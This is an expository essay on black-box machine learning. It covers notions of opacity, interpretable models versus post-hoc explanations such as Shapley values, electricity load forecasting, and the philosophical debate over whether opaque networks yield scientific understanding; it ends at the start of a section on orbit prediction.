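# Black-Box Machine Learning, Scientific Insight and Security in Critical Infrastructure

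## What makes a predictive model a black box

A predictive model is a black box when people can see its outputs but cannot follow why it produced them. The term comes up mostly in machine learning, where a computer fits a model to examples instead of running rules that a programmer wrote. Black-box models forecast electricity demand, look for cancer in medical images and predict how proteins fold, often very accurately. Critics say these models let scientists predict things without understanding them. They also say the models expose critical infrastructure to faults and attacks that are hard to see, diagnose or repair. Critical infrastructure includes power, water, transport, health care and other systems whose failure would seriously harm the public.

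In both charges, the alleged cause is opacity, the property that makes a model a black box. But an opaque model may also be badly tested, secret, or used in conditions its training data didn't cover, and any of these could do damage even if the model weren't opaque. Separating these problems from opacity requires a fairly exact definition of opacity, which is harder to give than it may seem.

### From examples to forecasts

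A grid operator who wants to predict tomorrow's electricity demand may have years of records that pair inputs, such as the temperature and the day of the week, with the demand that followed. In supervised learning, an algorithm searches a family of candidate formulas for one whose outputs come close to the recorded values. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes this process for neural networks. Designers choose the general shape of the formula, and the algorithm sets its adjustable numbers, called weights. A loss function scores each error, for instance by squaring the difference between the predicted and true values. The algorithm starts with some initial weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the average loss on the training data. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates which small change to the weights would lower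 the loss fastest, then makes that change.

A low loss on the training data proves little, because a flexible enough formula can memorise the answers. Builders therefore hold back some data as a test set. They use the model if it does well on that set, and otherwise change the settings and train again.

Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, followed this pattern with data from TransnetBW, which runs the transmission grid in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. They used data from January 2015 to September 2023 to train the models they built from scratch, the next twelve months for tuning, and the twelve after that for testing, with a new 24-hour forecast every hour. A good test score is evidence of how a model performs under conditions like those of the test. This test differed from real use in that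 the models received recorded weather, as is common practice, while an operator has only a weather forecast.

### Why some formulas resist reading

The simplest forecaster is a short equation. Here is one with invented numbers, in gigawatts (GW):

demand = 30 + 0.6 × (degrees below 15 °C, or zero if warmer) + 4 × (1 on a weekday, 0 otherwise)

Anyone who reads algebra can see from the equation that a winter day ten degrees colder adds 6 GW. They can also see, before any heatwave happens, that the equation will fail in one because it has no term for air conditioning.

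A decision tree is nearly as easy to read. It is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions (is it below 5 °C? is it a weekday?) with a number at the end of each path. Single trees tend to forecast crudely, so practitioners often train hundreds of them on varied samples of the data and average their answers, a method called a random forest. If a forest has 500 trees and each path has ten questions, one forecast requires 5,000 answers, and the whole model has up to 512,000 endpoints. A person can follow any single step but can't keep all of them in mind. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites an old psychological estimate that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two.

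A deep neural network consists of many simple units, or neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, and passes the result to the next layer. According to Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, these networks typically have millions of weights, and the largest have trillions. Such a model is hard to understand because of its size, and also because, as they point out, nothing in it explicitly represents a physical quantity. The 0.6 in the equation above is in gigawatts per degree, whereas a weight in the middle of a network has no such unit.

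*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) connects this to what the philosopher Paul Humphreys called "representational opacity". A network learns to compute intermediate quantities from its inputs, and these may not match any concept that specialists in the field use. The forest is less opaque in this sense because, although it has far too many splits for a person to follow, each one tests a named variable such as temperature or day of the week.

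### Opaque to whom, and about what

Philosophers mostly start from a definition that Humphreys (2009) gave for simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether the result deserves belief. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. Opacity is therefore relative to a person and a time. People can also disagree about which elements are relevant. Humphreys notes that one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to count.

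This definition leaves open where the ignorance comes from. In 2016, Jenna Burrell identified three sources, which Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, list as scale and complexity, corporate or state secrecy, and technical illiteracy, meaning the user's lack of training. Distinguishing them is useful because they call for different remedies. Disclosure can end secrecy and training can end illiteracy, but neither does much about complexity. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that developers who retrain a model every few weeks or months may replace it before anyone has finished reviewing it, so a model that people could understand in principle stays opaque in practice.

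Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets secrecy and illiteracy aside and asks what can stay hidden from a skilled reader with full access. The answer has three levels:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and particular data.

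A person can have any of these without the others. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew which calculation they wanted and ran it in two standard software packages. They had to compare the results to find coding errors that their field had missed. This was a structural failure. Cosmic rays that flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope cause a failure at the level of the run, which reading the code will not reveal. Similarly, in a power grid, a badly calibrated thermometer can ruin a forecast from an equation that everybody understands.

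Creel attributes the opacity of a computation to the number of steps and the way they interact. Humphreys had partly blamed speed, but Creel points out that a fast computation can leave a log for people to read at leisure.

Doboszewski and Elder report a further distinction for neural networks, between opacity about *how* a network learns and opacity about *what* it has learned. Stein and Raidl draw a similar distinction but focus more on how a network learns. They use *prediction opacity* to mean ignorance of which real-world patterns the trained function encodes, and *learning opacity* to mean a failure to understand how the weights changed during training. Even designers who can inspect every intermediate weight lack this understanding.

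Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three features that training shares with complex systems in nature. First, slight changes in the initial weights can change the outcome. Second, training involves feedback, since each update acts on the weights produced by earlier updates. Third, the outcome is sensitive to the training data. Removing these features would change the basic way networks learn, so they conclude that some opacity may be irreducible.

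That conclusion matters a lot to people who design and debug networks, but less to a grid operator who wants to know why tonight's forecast is so high. The operator's question is about prediction opacity. A model's predictions can be understandable even when the process that produced the model is not. For example, the three-term equation above would still be readable if an erratic and baffling procedure had produced it. Stein and Raidl expect that a better understanding of learning would also help explain predictions, which seems likely, but this is a hope about future research.

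### Five cases

The three-term equation is about as transparent as a model can be, but it is still opaque to someone who cannot read algebra. Transparency makes errors easier to find but does not prevent them, and the equation can still give a wrong result if an input is wrong.

A person can inspect every part of the 500-tree forest and, with patience, trace one forecast by hand. Creel replies to such examples that tracing one path from input to output achieves much less than knowing the whole model. Tracing the forecast for a cold Tuesday doesn't show what the forest will predict for a warm January. The forest is therefore a black box solely because it is complex.

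Publishing the weights of a deep network removes the secrecy but does not make the network understandable. Creel notes that someone with the weights and an input image could trace the response of every neuron and arrive at the network's classification, and still not know why it came out that way or how much each neuron contributed. Publication does let outsiders run the network and test it as much as they like, which is valuable even if they do not understand it.

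COMPAS is a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce the documented formula for violent offences. It is a weighted sum of five terms: age, age at first arrest, and three scales, one for history of violence, one for education and work, and one for past noncompliance. The formula is short, but the vendor, Northpointe, keeps the weights secret and computes the scales from a questionnaire with 137 variables.

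It is also unclear whether COMPAS uses its documented formula. According to the documentation, the violent and general scores both depend linearly on age. If so, the lowest score at each age should fall along a straight line, provided that at most ages somebody in the data has the minimum on every other factor. Rudin and colleagues plotted the scores from Broward County, Florida, and found a bend. The lowest general scores dropped steeply with age until about 33, more gently until about 50, and more gently still after that. The news organisation ProPublica had assumed a linear dependence on age when it concluded that COMPAS scores depended on race even after allowing for criminal history, and on this evidence its conclusion does not follow. Rudin and colleagues cannot confirm their own reconstruction, since only the designers have the true formula. The claim that COMPAS is a simple model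 kept secret therefore relies on the vendor's own description.

The last case is a microscope, rather than a predictive model, used by a biologist who knows no optics. The microscope is opaque to the biologist by Humphreys's definition, but hardly anyone thinks the biologist should stop using it. Humphreys mentions that philosophers have long disputed whether the user of an instrument needs to know what happens between input and output. Doboszewski and Elder, citing Ian Hacking's discussion of microscopes, hold that trust can rest on how an instrument performs. The biologist can also ask someone who knows optics how the microscope works, but nobody can give an equivalent explanation of a large neural network.

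On its own, Humphreys's definition makes almost every tool opaque to almost everybody. It becomes useful when we specify who cannot follow the tool, what about it they cannot follow, and whether anyone else could. An argument against black boxes that rests on COMPAS is largely an argument against secrecy, so disclosure might answer it, but disclosure would not answer the same argument about a deep network.

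### Interpretable models and explanations after the fact

When a model is opaque because it is complex, its builders have two broad options. They can build a model that people can read instead, or they can keep the black box and attach an explanation to it.

An interpretable model, for Rudin, is one whose form its builders constrain so that it is useful to someone or respects what they know about the subject. A builder might require a winter demand forecast never to fall as the weather gets colder, or might allow it only five terms. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the idea as an optimisation problem: find the model that minimises

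average loss + C × (penalty for being hard to interpret)

where the number C sets how much accuracy the builder would give up for a more readable model. What belongs in the penalty depends on the field. Using few inputs makes sense for a table of patient records and none for a photograph, where a model that looks at only six pixels would enlighten nobody. Rudin holds for this reason that no all-purpose definition of interpretability can exist. How much accuracy the constraint costs in practice, if any, is a separate dispute.

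A post-hoc explanation leaves the black box in place and uses a second method to describe its outputs. Rudin's main objection is that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, it would be the model and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. It can also match the model's outputs while using different features. For example, if a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, and race correlates with both, a rule based on race might mimic the predictions quite well even though the model never uses race.

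The first part of this objection is strongest against explanations meant to substitute for the whole model. Some methods explain only a single output, and they can be exactly right about that number. One such method, feature attribution, assigns each input a share of the output. The second part of the objection still applies to it, as an example shows.

### Dividing a forecast into shares

Suppose a model forecasts 40 GW of demand when given no information about the day. It forecasts 44 GW when given only that the day is cold, 42 GW when given only that it is a weekday, and 48 GW when given both. How much of the 8 GW increase should be attributed to the cold?

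The answer depends on which fact is added first. If the cold comes first, it adds 4 GW (from 40 to 44) and the weekday then adds another 4. If the weekday comes first, it adds only 2 and the cold then adds 6. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, average each fact's contribution over the possible orders. The cold gets (4 + 6) / 2 = 5 GW and the weekday gets (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 GW. These shares and the baseline add up to the forecast: 40 + 5 + 3 = 48 GW.

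With n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! × ( f(S with i) − f(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, s is the size of S, and f(S) is the forecast from S alone. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the popular method SHAP on this formula. They proved that, among attributions that add up in this way, only the Shapley values meet three conditions: the shares sum to the output, an absent input gets a share of zero, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before in every combination.

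The proof does not specify how to calculate a model's output when an input is missing. Most models cannot run with a missing input, so practitioners usually fill the gap with values from other data and average the results. Hertel and colleagues avoided this by using forecasting models that accept missing inputs. The amount of computation is also a difficulty, because n inputs have 2ⁿ combinations, which is over a billion for thirty inputs. Hertel and colleagues sorted their inputs into seven groups, four for periods of past demand and one each for temperature, sunshine and holidays. This gave 128 combinations for each forecast, few enough to compute exactly.

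The shares also lose information. In the example, the cold alone adds 4 GW and the weekday alone adds 2, so 2 of the 8 GW appear only when the two occur together. The method splits those 2 evenly, but the shares don't show this. Someone who saw only "cold 5, weekday 3" might expect the model to forecast 45 GW when its only input is that the day is cold, but it would forecast 44. The shares also describe the model rather than the weather or the customers, so a model that had learned a false pattern would get equally tidy shares. Whether the shares help an operator catch a bad forecast has to be tested by experiment.

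### Where the models sit in a power grid

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes, such as the sensors and pump controllers in a waterworks or the circuit breakers in a substation. Unlike errors in office computing, OT errors can directly cause physical changes, such as opening a valve or cutting off a town's water or power. Predictive models often advise the people or programs that issue commands to this equipment, rather than issue them directly.

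The load forecast, a prediction of how much electricity customers will draw at a given time, is the standard example. Generation has to match consumption from moment to moment, and large power stations take hours to start, so operators use the forecast to schedule them in advance. Because forecasts can be wrong and power stations can break down, operators also keep spare generating capacity ready, called a reserve. If the forecast is 48 GW, demand turns out to be 50 GW and the reserve is 3 GW, the reserve covers the error and customers notice nothing. If a 1.5 GW power station also fails in that hour, the grid is 0.5 GW short. The harm a bad forecast does therefore depends heavily on how much reserve is available, whether or not anyone can read the model that produced the forecast.

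Engineers distinguish safety, which concerns accidental harm, from security, which concerns deliberate harm. A model receives the same inputs and returns the same wrong forecast whether a thermometer drifts by five degrees, which is a safety problem, or an intruder shifts the reading by that amount, which is a security problem. But thermometers drift regardless of the state of the grid, so engineers can estimate from past records how often it happens and how much reserve to hold against it, whereas an intruder can time the attack for the hour when the reserve is lowest.

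## The argument that opaque models withhold scientific understanding

In 2021 researchers trained neural networks to forecast global weather from earlier weather data and some information on terrain and sunlight. They built almost no meteorology into the networks. Beisbart writes in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* that the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European forecasting centre, and that later networks have beaten the conventional models.

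A person who uses a network to predict thunderstorms may learn that one is coming, but it isn't obvious that they learn anything about why. Critics therefore worry that black-box models let scientists predict without understanding. This worry is older than these networks. In a 2013 blog post that Beisbart quotes, Artem Kaznatcheev complained that "blind statistics on big data" wins funding with quick practical results, at the expense of the understanding that science needs in the long run.

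### Prediction, explanation, understanding and reliability

Statisticians had a version of this dispute before deep learning took off. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described two cultures among people who analyse data. Members of one culture assume that the data came from a random process of a given form, such as a straight-line relationship plus noise, and use the data to estimate its parameters. Members of the other treat the process as unknown and look for an algorithm that predicts well. Breiman, who invented the random forest, thought that statisticians' almost exclusive commitment to the first approach had led to irrelevant theory and questionable conclusions. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, wrote that computer scientists had meanwhile largely ignored traditional statistics, often with success.

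The three-term equation for electricity demand belongs to the first culture and the 500-tree forest to the second. In the equation, each degree of cold adds 0.6 GW to demand. Customers may not actually behave this way, and people who find the equation easy to read may believe it too readily. Someone can therefore be able to read a model without understanding the thing it models.

A prediction states what will happen. Beisbart treats an explanation as an argument that leads to the phenomenon and contains something extra, such as a law of nature, a cause, a mechanism or a pattern of reasoning that also covers many other phenomena. An explanation can have any degree of complexity. Justin (2024), in *Deep Learning in Science*, reports an argument by the philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher that a deduction from a law of nature is still an explanation if it is too long for anyone to follow.

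Understanding, by contrast, is something a person has. In Henk de Regt's account, which Beisbart summarises, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that fits the evidence, is consistent, and rests on an *intelligible* theory. A theory is intelligible to people who can see roughly what follows from it without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as fast-moving molecules can tell at once that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside. Understanding in this sense lets a person say what would happen if conditions changed. It differs from the feeling of having understood, which people can also get from bad explanations.

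A thermometer or a model is reliable under given conditions if it gives the right answer often enough, even if nobody knows how it works.

### The argument in steps

The charge against black-box models can now be put as a short argument:

1. To understand a phenomenon through a model, a person has to grasp how the model works.
2. Nobody can grasp how a deep neural network works in the way that step 1 requires.
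3. So deep networks predict phenomena without giving anybody an understanding of them.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. It rules out only understanding that comes from the network, so a meteorologist who uses one can still understand thunderstorms from a textbook.

The first premise has some intuitive appeal. Philosophers of science have often held that simple, idealised models give more understanding than complex ones because they let people answer more questions about what would happen if things were different. If scientists can't follow a model, it is hard to see how they could use it to understand the world.

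But "how the model works" could mean the computation, which is the numbers the computer multiplies and in what order, or the content, which is the facts about the world that the outputs depend on, and how. People can know either one without the other. Someone who runs the demand equation on a pocket calculator knows the content and probably has no idea what the chip is doing. Someone with the published weights of a deep network knows the computation but not which facts the outputs depend on. Much of the disagreement about the first premise is over which of these meanings it uses.

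### Sullivan's case against the first premise

Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* makes the best-known objection to the premise, and it starts with an easily understood model. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether a city could become segregated from individual preferences alone. He placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard to represent people of two races, and left some squares empty. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, he moved it to the nearest empty square. He repeated this until no coin needed to move. The board ended up segregated, even though his rule allowed every coin to be in a local minority.

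Sullivan draws two lessons from this. The first is that transparency isn't enough for understanding. When Schelling introduced the model, it showed only how segregation could arise. No evidence connected it to real people's reasons for moving, and researchers didn't test it against such evidence until many years later. If they had found that institutional racism caused all segregation, the model would not have explained segregation in any actual city, however easy it was to follow.

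Much of a model's working can also stay hidden without weakening its explanation. Nobody needs to know which programming language a computer version of Schelling's model uses, or when coin 267 moved and where it went. The explanation depends on the rule and the overall pattern, so listing every move would not improve it.

Sullivan attributes limits on understanding to *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Sullivan concedes that Schelling's model could hardly explain anything if all we knew about it were that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out, but thinks that deep networks are less opaque than that. Their builders choose the architecture and the training method. They can also get a rough idea of what a network has learned by using tools such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected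 the output.

To show that link uncertainty does the damage, Sullivan compares three deep networks that are about equally opaque.

The network with the strongest link sorts photographs of skin into melanomas and healthy moles, and its developers reported that it did better than dermatologists. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so they have good reason to think the network is using something relevant. With its help, they can explain to a patient why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The link doesn't hold for everyone, though, because the developers trained the network mainly on white skin and it is unreliable on other skin tones.

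Developers at Mount Sinai in New York trained a model called Deep Patient on the medical records of about 700,000 patients, then tested how well it predicted 78 conditions in 76,214 of them. It improved accuracy by 15% and did well even on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. But it did badly on diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. The developers guessed that because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, having had the test is weak evidence of whether a patient is ill. This suggests that the model was partly predicting from doctors' decisions to order tests, rather than from anything that causes disease.

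The link is weakest for a network that Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski described in a 2018 paper, which predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given several pictures each of a gay person and a straight person, it identified the gay person 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that hormone exposure before birth shapes both sexual orientation and the face. But many of the features the network used reflected grooming and how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones in the womb.

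Doctors get some understanding from the melanoma network and less from Deep Patient, and nobody gets any understanding of the origins of sexual orientation from the third network. Sullivan concludes that opacity cannot explain these differences, since the three networks are equally opaque.

This comparison shows that the link matters, but I don't think it can show that opacity doesn't matter, because the models it compares are equally opaque. To test opacity, we would need two models with equally good evidence behind them, one readable and one not. Suppose the three-term demand equation and a deep network had forecast equally well for ten winters. Anyone who reads the equation can foresee that it will fail in a heatwave. To find out whether the network would fail too, somebody has to think of testing it on a hot day and then judge whether its answer is sensible. The readable model makes it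 easier to say what would happen if conditions changed, which is a large part of understanding.

The photographs case also supports both sides of the argument. Researchers could tell that the link was broken because they had found out, at least roughly, what the network was relying on, and some of the evidence about the link came from looking inside the model.

### Why a strong link may not explain anything

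Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz replied to Sullivan in 2022. As Justin reports their argument, the deep networks in these examples provide successful predictions, accounts of how something is possible, and hints for further research, which are useful but far from an actual explanation. They also doubt whether Deep Patient shows how something is possible in the sense that Schelling's checkerboard model does. Schelling's model shows a process that could produce segregation, whereas Deep Patient shows that schizophrenia can be predicted from medical records without showing a process that could produce it.

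In the later paper, Beisbart looks for the exact point at which understanding fails. Beisbart uses a deliberately simple case, in which scientists know how to train a network and it predicts well, but they haven't investigated it further. Their prediction rests on an argument with two premises. The first is the input, such as today's temperatures and pressures. The second is that tomorrow's weather depends on today's in whatever way the network computes. Together these imply the forecast.

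This argument doesn't give the scientists an explanation of tomorrow's weather. Its second premise isn't a known law, and it doesn't name a cause or describe a mechanism. It might break down into parts that do, but the scientists don't know whether it does. Even if the network contains an explanation, they can't state it, accept it for good reasons or reason from it.

Beisbart contrasts this with an ordinary weather simulation. No human can follow all of its calculations, so it is opaque in Humphreys's sense. But its programmers know that it contains laws, because they built it on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and also explain many phenomena other than weather. A deep network lacks a description of its work in terms of air, heat and pressure. Beisbart therefore gives up the first premise when it is about computation but defends it when it is about content.

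This is also why relying on link uncertainty alone is a mistake. Strong evidence that a model tracks real correlations makes for a strong link, but nobody may know whether the model has captured anything that would explain those correlations. I find this the most convincing point in the exchange. Sullivan is right that evidence about the world is indispensable, but it can show that a model's answers are correct without showing why.

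One could argue that the network still gives a forecaster understanding. A forecaster who has used it for years might get a feel for which conditions make it predict storms. Beisbart allows that this is a kind of understanding, a grasp of how things in the atmosphere are connected, but denies that the forecaster can explain a storm. The forecaster could also change the inputs and run the network again to see what would happen under other conditions. Beisbart replies that, strictly speaking, any understanding would then belong to the human and the computer together, while the question is what the human understands. This reply seems a little harsh, since scientists use computers to work out the consequences of their theories all the time. A more serious objection is that the forecaster still has no explanation to reason from.

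Beisbart has no objection in principle to inferring that a network has found real laws or causes if it predicts well across an extremely broad range of cases, but thinks that present networks typically cover too narrow a range, where correlations may be enough for good predictions. Researchers have sometimes shown that a network contains a law, as in an experiment with planetary orbits, but in that experiment they had built much of Newton's physics into the network beforehand.

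A more radical response is that the network itself understands. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that deep learning systems often understand their subject, in the sense that they contain an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to its target and supports reliable prediction. But Freeborn finds that this understanding generally falls short of the scientific ideal. It doesn't match the symbols people use to describe the subject, doesn't explicitly reduce the phenomenon to simpler parts, and unifies different phenomena only weakly. Even if Freeborn is right that machines can understand things, this doesn't help scientists who can't access that understanding.

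### Whether the second premise is permanent

According to the second premise, nobody can have the relevant kind of understanding of how a deep network works. If that kind of understanding concerns content, the premise is true of many networks when their training ends, but it is much less clear that it has to remain true.

Some of the progress comes from running a model many times without examining its internal workings. Beisbart describes work by Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger on a random forest that reproduces changes in the Earth's average temperature. They ran it once with the warming influence of human activity among its inputs and once without. Only the first run reproduced the warming that has occurred, which suggests that human activity is at least part of the cause. They could draw this conclusion without following the individual trees.

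Changing one input to a model can identify a cause only if the model has the relationship right and the input isn't standing in for another cause that the model leaves out. Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand from inputs that include ice cream sales but not temperature. Setting sales to zero would lower the forecast, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that ice cream uses a lot of electricity. Climate scientists can rule out mistakes like this because they already know a good deal about what warms the atmosphere. Even then, the experiment identifies one cause but not the mechanism, which has to be worked out by other means. Beisbart accepts that networks can contribute to understanding in this way, as long as nobody mistakes the contribution for a full explanation.

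In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner answer the worry in neuroscience that researchers who model the brain with artificial networks are just swapping one black box for another. They accept that the networks are difficult to understand, but deny that prediction and understanding fundamentally trade off. If they are right, the second premise describes work that researchers haven't done yet, and that may be very hard, rather than a permanent barrier.

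### When mistakes are costly

Sullivan has since given the model's internal workings a larger role. *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* starts from what philosophers call inductive risk, the risk of doing harm by accepting a false claim. Sullivan argues that the greater this risk, the more evidence we should require before accepting that a model explains something.

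Some of that evidence has to come from outside the model. Suppose researchers want to know whether US police stop drivers because of their race. One team used records that listed each driver's race as the officer perceived it. The team suggested that asking the driver, or having a third person judge from a licence photograph, might be more accurate. A study based on poor labels could wrongly clear the police and so prevent a needed reform. The labels therefore need more scrutiny than they would in a study whose errors were harmless, however transparent the model is.

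Other evidence has to come from inside the network. Researchers who build a traditional model put the dependencies in on purpose, but with a deep network they have to extract them afterwards and may do so wrongly. Sullivan argues that when the stakes are higher, researchers need better proof that the extracted dependencies are the ones the network uses. A rough check may be enough for a program that reads handwritten digits, but not for the sexual orientation network, given the long history of people using facial features to justify racism and eugenics. Saliency maps showed that this network gave a lot of weight to make-up and hairstyle. If one method of inspection is more reliable but needs much more computing power, researchers working on a high-stakes question should still use it.

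This brings Sullivan closer to Beisbart, since both now want to know what the model relies on. But the stakes seem to determine how sure researchers should be before they publish or claim to understand something, rather than whether they understand it. Two researchers with the same model and the same evidence presumably understand equally well, even if one of them lives in a country where a mistake would get people arrested.

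### Trusting a model that nobody understands

An operator scheduling power stations for tomorrow needs good grounds for believing the demand forecast, but doesn't necessarily need to know why demand will be high. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, and later Durán and Karin Jongsma, defended a view about such cases called computational reliabilism. As Doboszewski and Elder summarise it, people are justified in believing an algorithm's results if it produces trustworthy results most of the time, whether or not they know its inner workings.

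Computational reliabilism rejects the further inference from "nobody understands this model" to "nobody should trust it", but it doesn't refute the argument about understanding.

It is hard to know how far a model's good record extends. Doboszewski and Elder give an example from cosmology in which researchers trained a model on about a million simulated galaxies. It could estimate the density of matter in a whole simulated universe to within about 10% from the properties of a single galaxy. But it failed on galaxies from a different simulation program, and a model trained on that program's galaxies failed on the original ones. Because the network was opaque, the researchers couldn't easily tell why. The change of program is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which people use it. The model's accuracy within one simulation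 did not show that it would fail on another.

Doboszewski and Elder work out what would justify trust in a hard case, the imaging of black holes. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world into what is effectively one Earth-sized dish. Since most of that dish is missing, the data have large gaps, and many very different images would fit them. Algorithms fill the gaps by making assumptions, for instance that the image is fairly smooth. The process is slow, and an image the collaboration published in 2025 used observations from 2021. Machine learning could clear the backlog, but astronomers would then rely on a black box for part of their telescope.

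Doboszewski and Elder think that this can be acceptable, and set out four conditions:

- The training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, including ones that researchers don't expect.
- Researchers should keep track of any bias that their choices introduce.
- They should test the algorithm on ground that other methods have already explored.
- If they want to use it on new ground, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

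The first three conditions are enough for watching how a familiar black hole changes over time. The fourth is also needed for a task such as producing a sharper image than astronomers have had before. When all the relevant conditions hold, Doboszewski and Elder see little reason to insist that the algorithm be interpretable.

Their example of success is a search for asteroid trails in pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope. Volunteers, 11,482 in all, found 1,488 trails, which researchers used to train an algorithm that then flagged 2,487 new ones. The scientists checked these and confirmed 1,701. Nearly a third of the algorithm's finds went unconfirmed, so "reliable" describes the whole procedure, including the checking, more fairly than it describes the algorithm alone.

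Independence is a hard condition to meet, as an algorithm called PRIMO shows. PRIMO has produced a picture of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that is about twice as sharp as the original. It learned what black holes look like from 30,720 snapshots of simulations, and its developers chose the mass of the simulated black holes partly on the basis of the earlier analysis of the same observations. Agreement between PRIMO's picture and the older one is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the two had nothing in common. The problem is that PRIMO shares some assumptions with the methods that would have to check it. PRIMO isn't a deep network, and its method isn't usually considered opaque.

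The worst opacity that Doboszewski and Elder find is in physics simulations, not machine learning. Astronomers have compared simulations of Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, with eleven facts drawn from observation. No simulation matches all eleven. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one test when the astronomers ran them for longer. The astronomers can't tell whether the physics is incomplete, a measurement is wrong or the numerical methods are at fault. This complicates Beisbart's contrast between networks and simulations, because people who put known laws into a model can still be unable to say why it goes wrong.

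Doboszewski and Elder advise against trusting an opaque algorithm on its own, yet it would be most valuable where no good independent method exists to check it. Where such methods do exist, it mostly saves time. A load forecast is easier to check than a picture of a black hole in one respect, because operators can compare it with actual demand every day. But they can do so only after they have acted, and very few days bring an exceptional heatwave.

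### Which scientific aims the argument affects

Not every scientific project aims at understanding. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* uses cancer research to show that whether scientists need to understand a model depends on their goal. To explain a tumour by its mechanism, biologists have to say which genes, proteins and other parts are involved and how they interact, which means matching the parts of the model to the parts of the cell. Models in this field tend to predict better when they have more inputs, so the best predictors are also the hardest to translate into a mechanism, and the paper considers the task impossible. If the goal is instead to sort tumours into molecular types, biologists can compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements, and they don't need to know how the model produced those classes.

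Opacity hinders explanation but hardly affects classification. The paper points out that molecular biologists have regarded mechanisms as the aim of their field, and that a tool that classifies well will tend to draw them towards classification. A field could therefore give up on explanation without anyone deciding that it should.

So the first premise is false if it means that scientists have to follow a model's computation. Schelling's checkerboard and the weather simulation are counterexamples. A narrower premise is still true: to use a model to understand why something happens, a person has to know what in the world the model's outputs depend on, and have evidence that the dependence is real. The second premise is true of many deep networks when scientists only train them and read off the answers, but it may stop being true when scientists investigate further.

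With these changes, the argument still holds against anyone who claims to have explained the weather, a disease or a tumour by running a network they have not investigated. It is weaker when researchers use many runs of a model to look for possible causes and know enough about the subject to rule out the false ones. It gives no reason to avoid opaque models for forecasting, sorting or imaging, which need reliability, or for suggesting hypotheses to test by other means. The philosopher Eamon Duede separates this last use, in discovery, from justification.

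Even Sullivan agrees that a black box is an obstacle to understanding the model itself. A grid operator can usually do without that understanding. But after a forecast goes badly wrong, engineers have to explain the model's behaviour as well as the customers', so good evidence about customers won't be enough.

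## Accurate predictions without the underlying law

Beisbart allows that good predictions across an extremely broad range of cases could be evidence that a network has found a real law. Planetary motion is a convenient test case because physicists already know the law and a computer can simulate any number of planets. It also has two famous theories that predict the same orbits, though only one explains them.

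In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Later that century Isaac Newton proposed that any two bodies attract each other with a force

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. With Newton's laws of motion, this formula implies Kepler's ellipses. It also answers questions that the ellipses leave open. If the sun had twice its mass, it would pull on each planet twice as hard, and a planet twice as far away would feel a quarter of the pull. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, notes that Newton also used the law to predict tides, the orbits of comets and the motion of the Moon.

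A network could learn Newton's law without containing the formula in symbols. Its outputs would only need to depend on masses and distances as the law requires, including on tasks it was not trained for. Researchers have checked for this by training networks on new tasks that need the law, by searching their internal values for the force, and by asking language models to state the law. These methods don't always give the same result.

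### A network that predicts orbits

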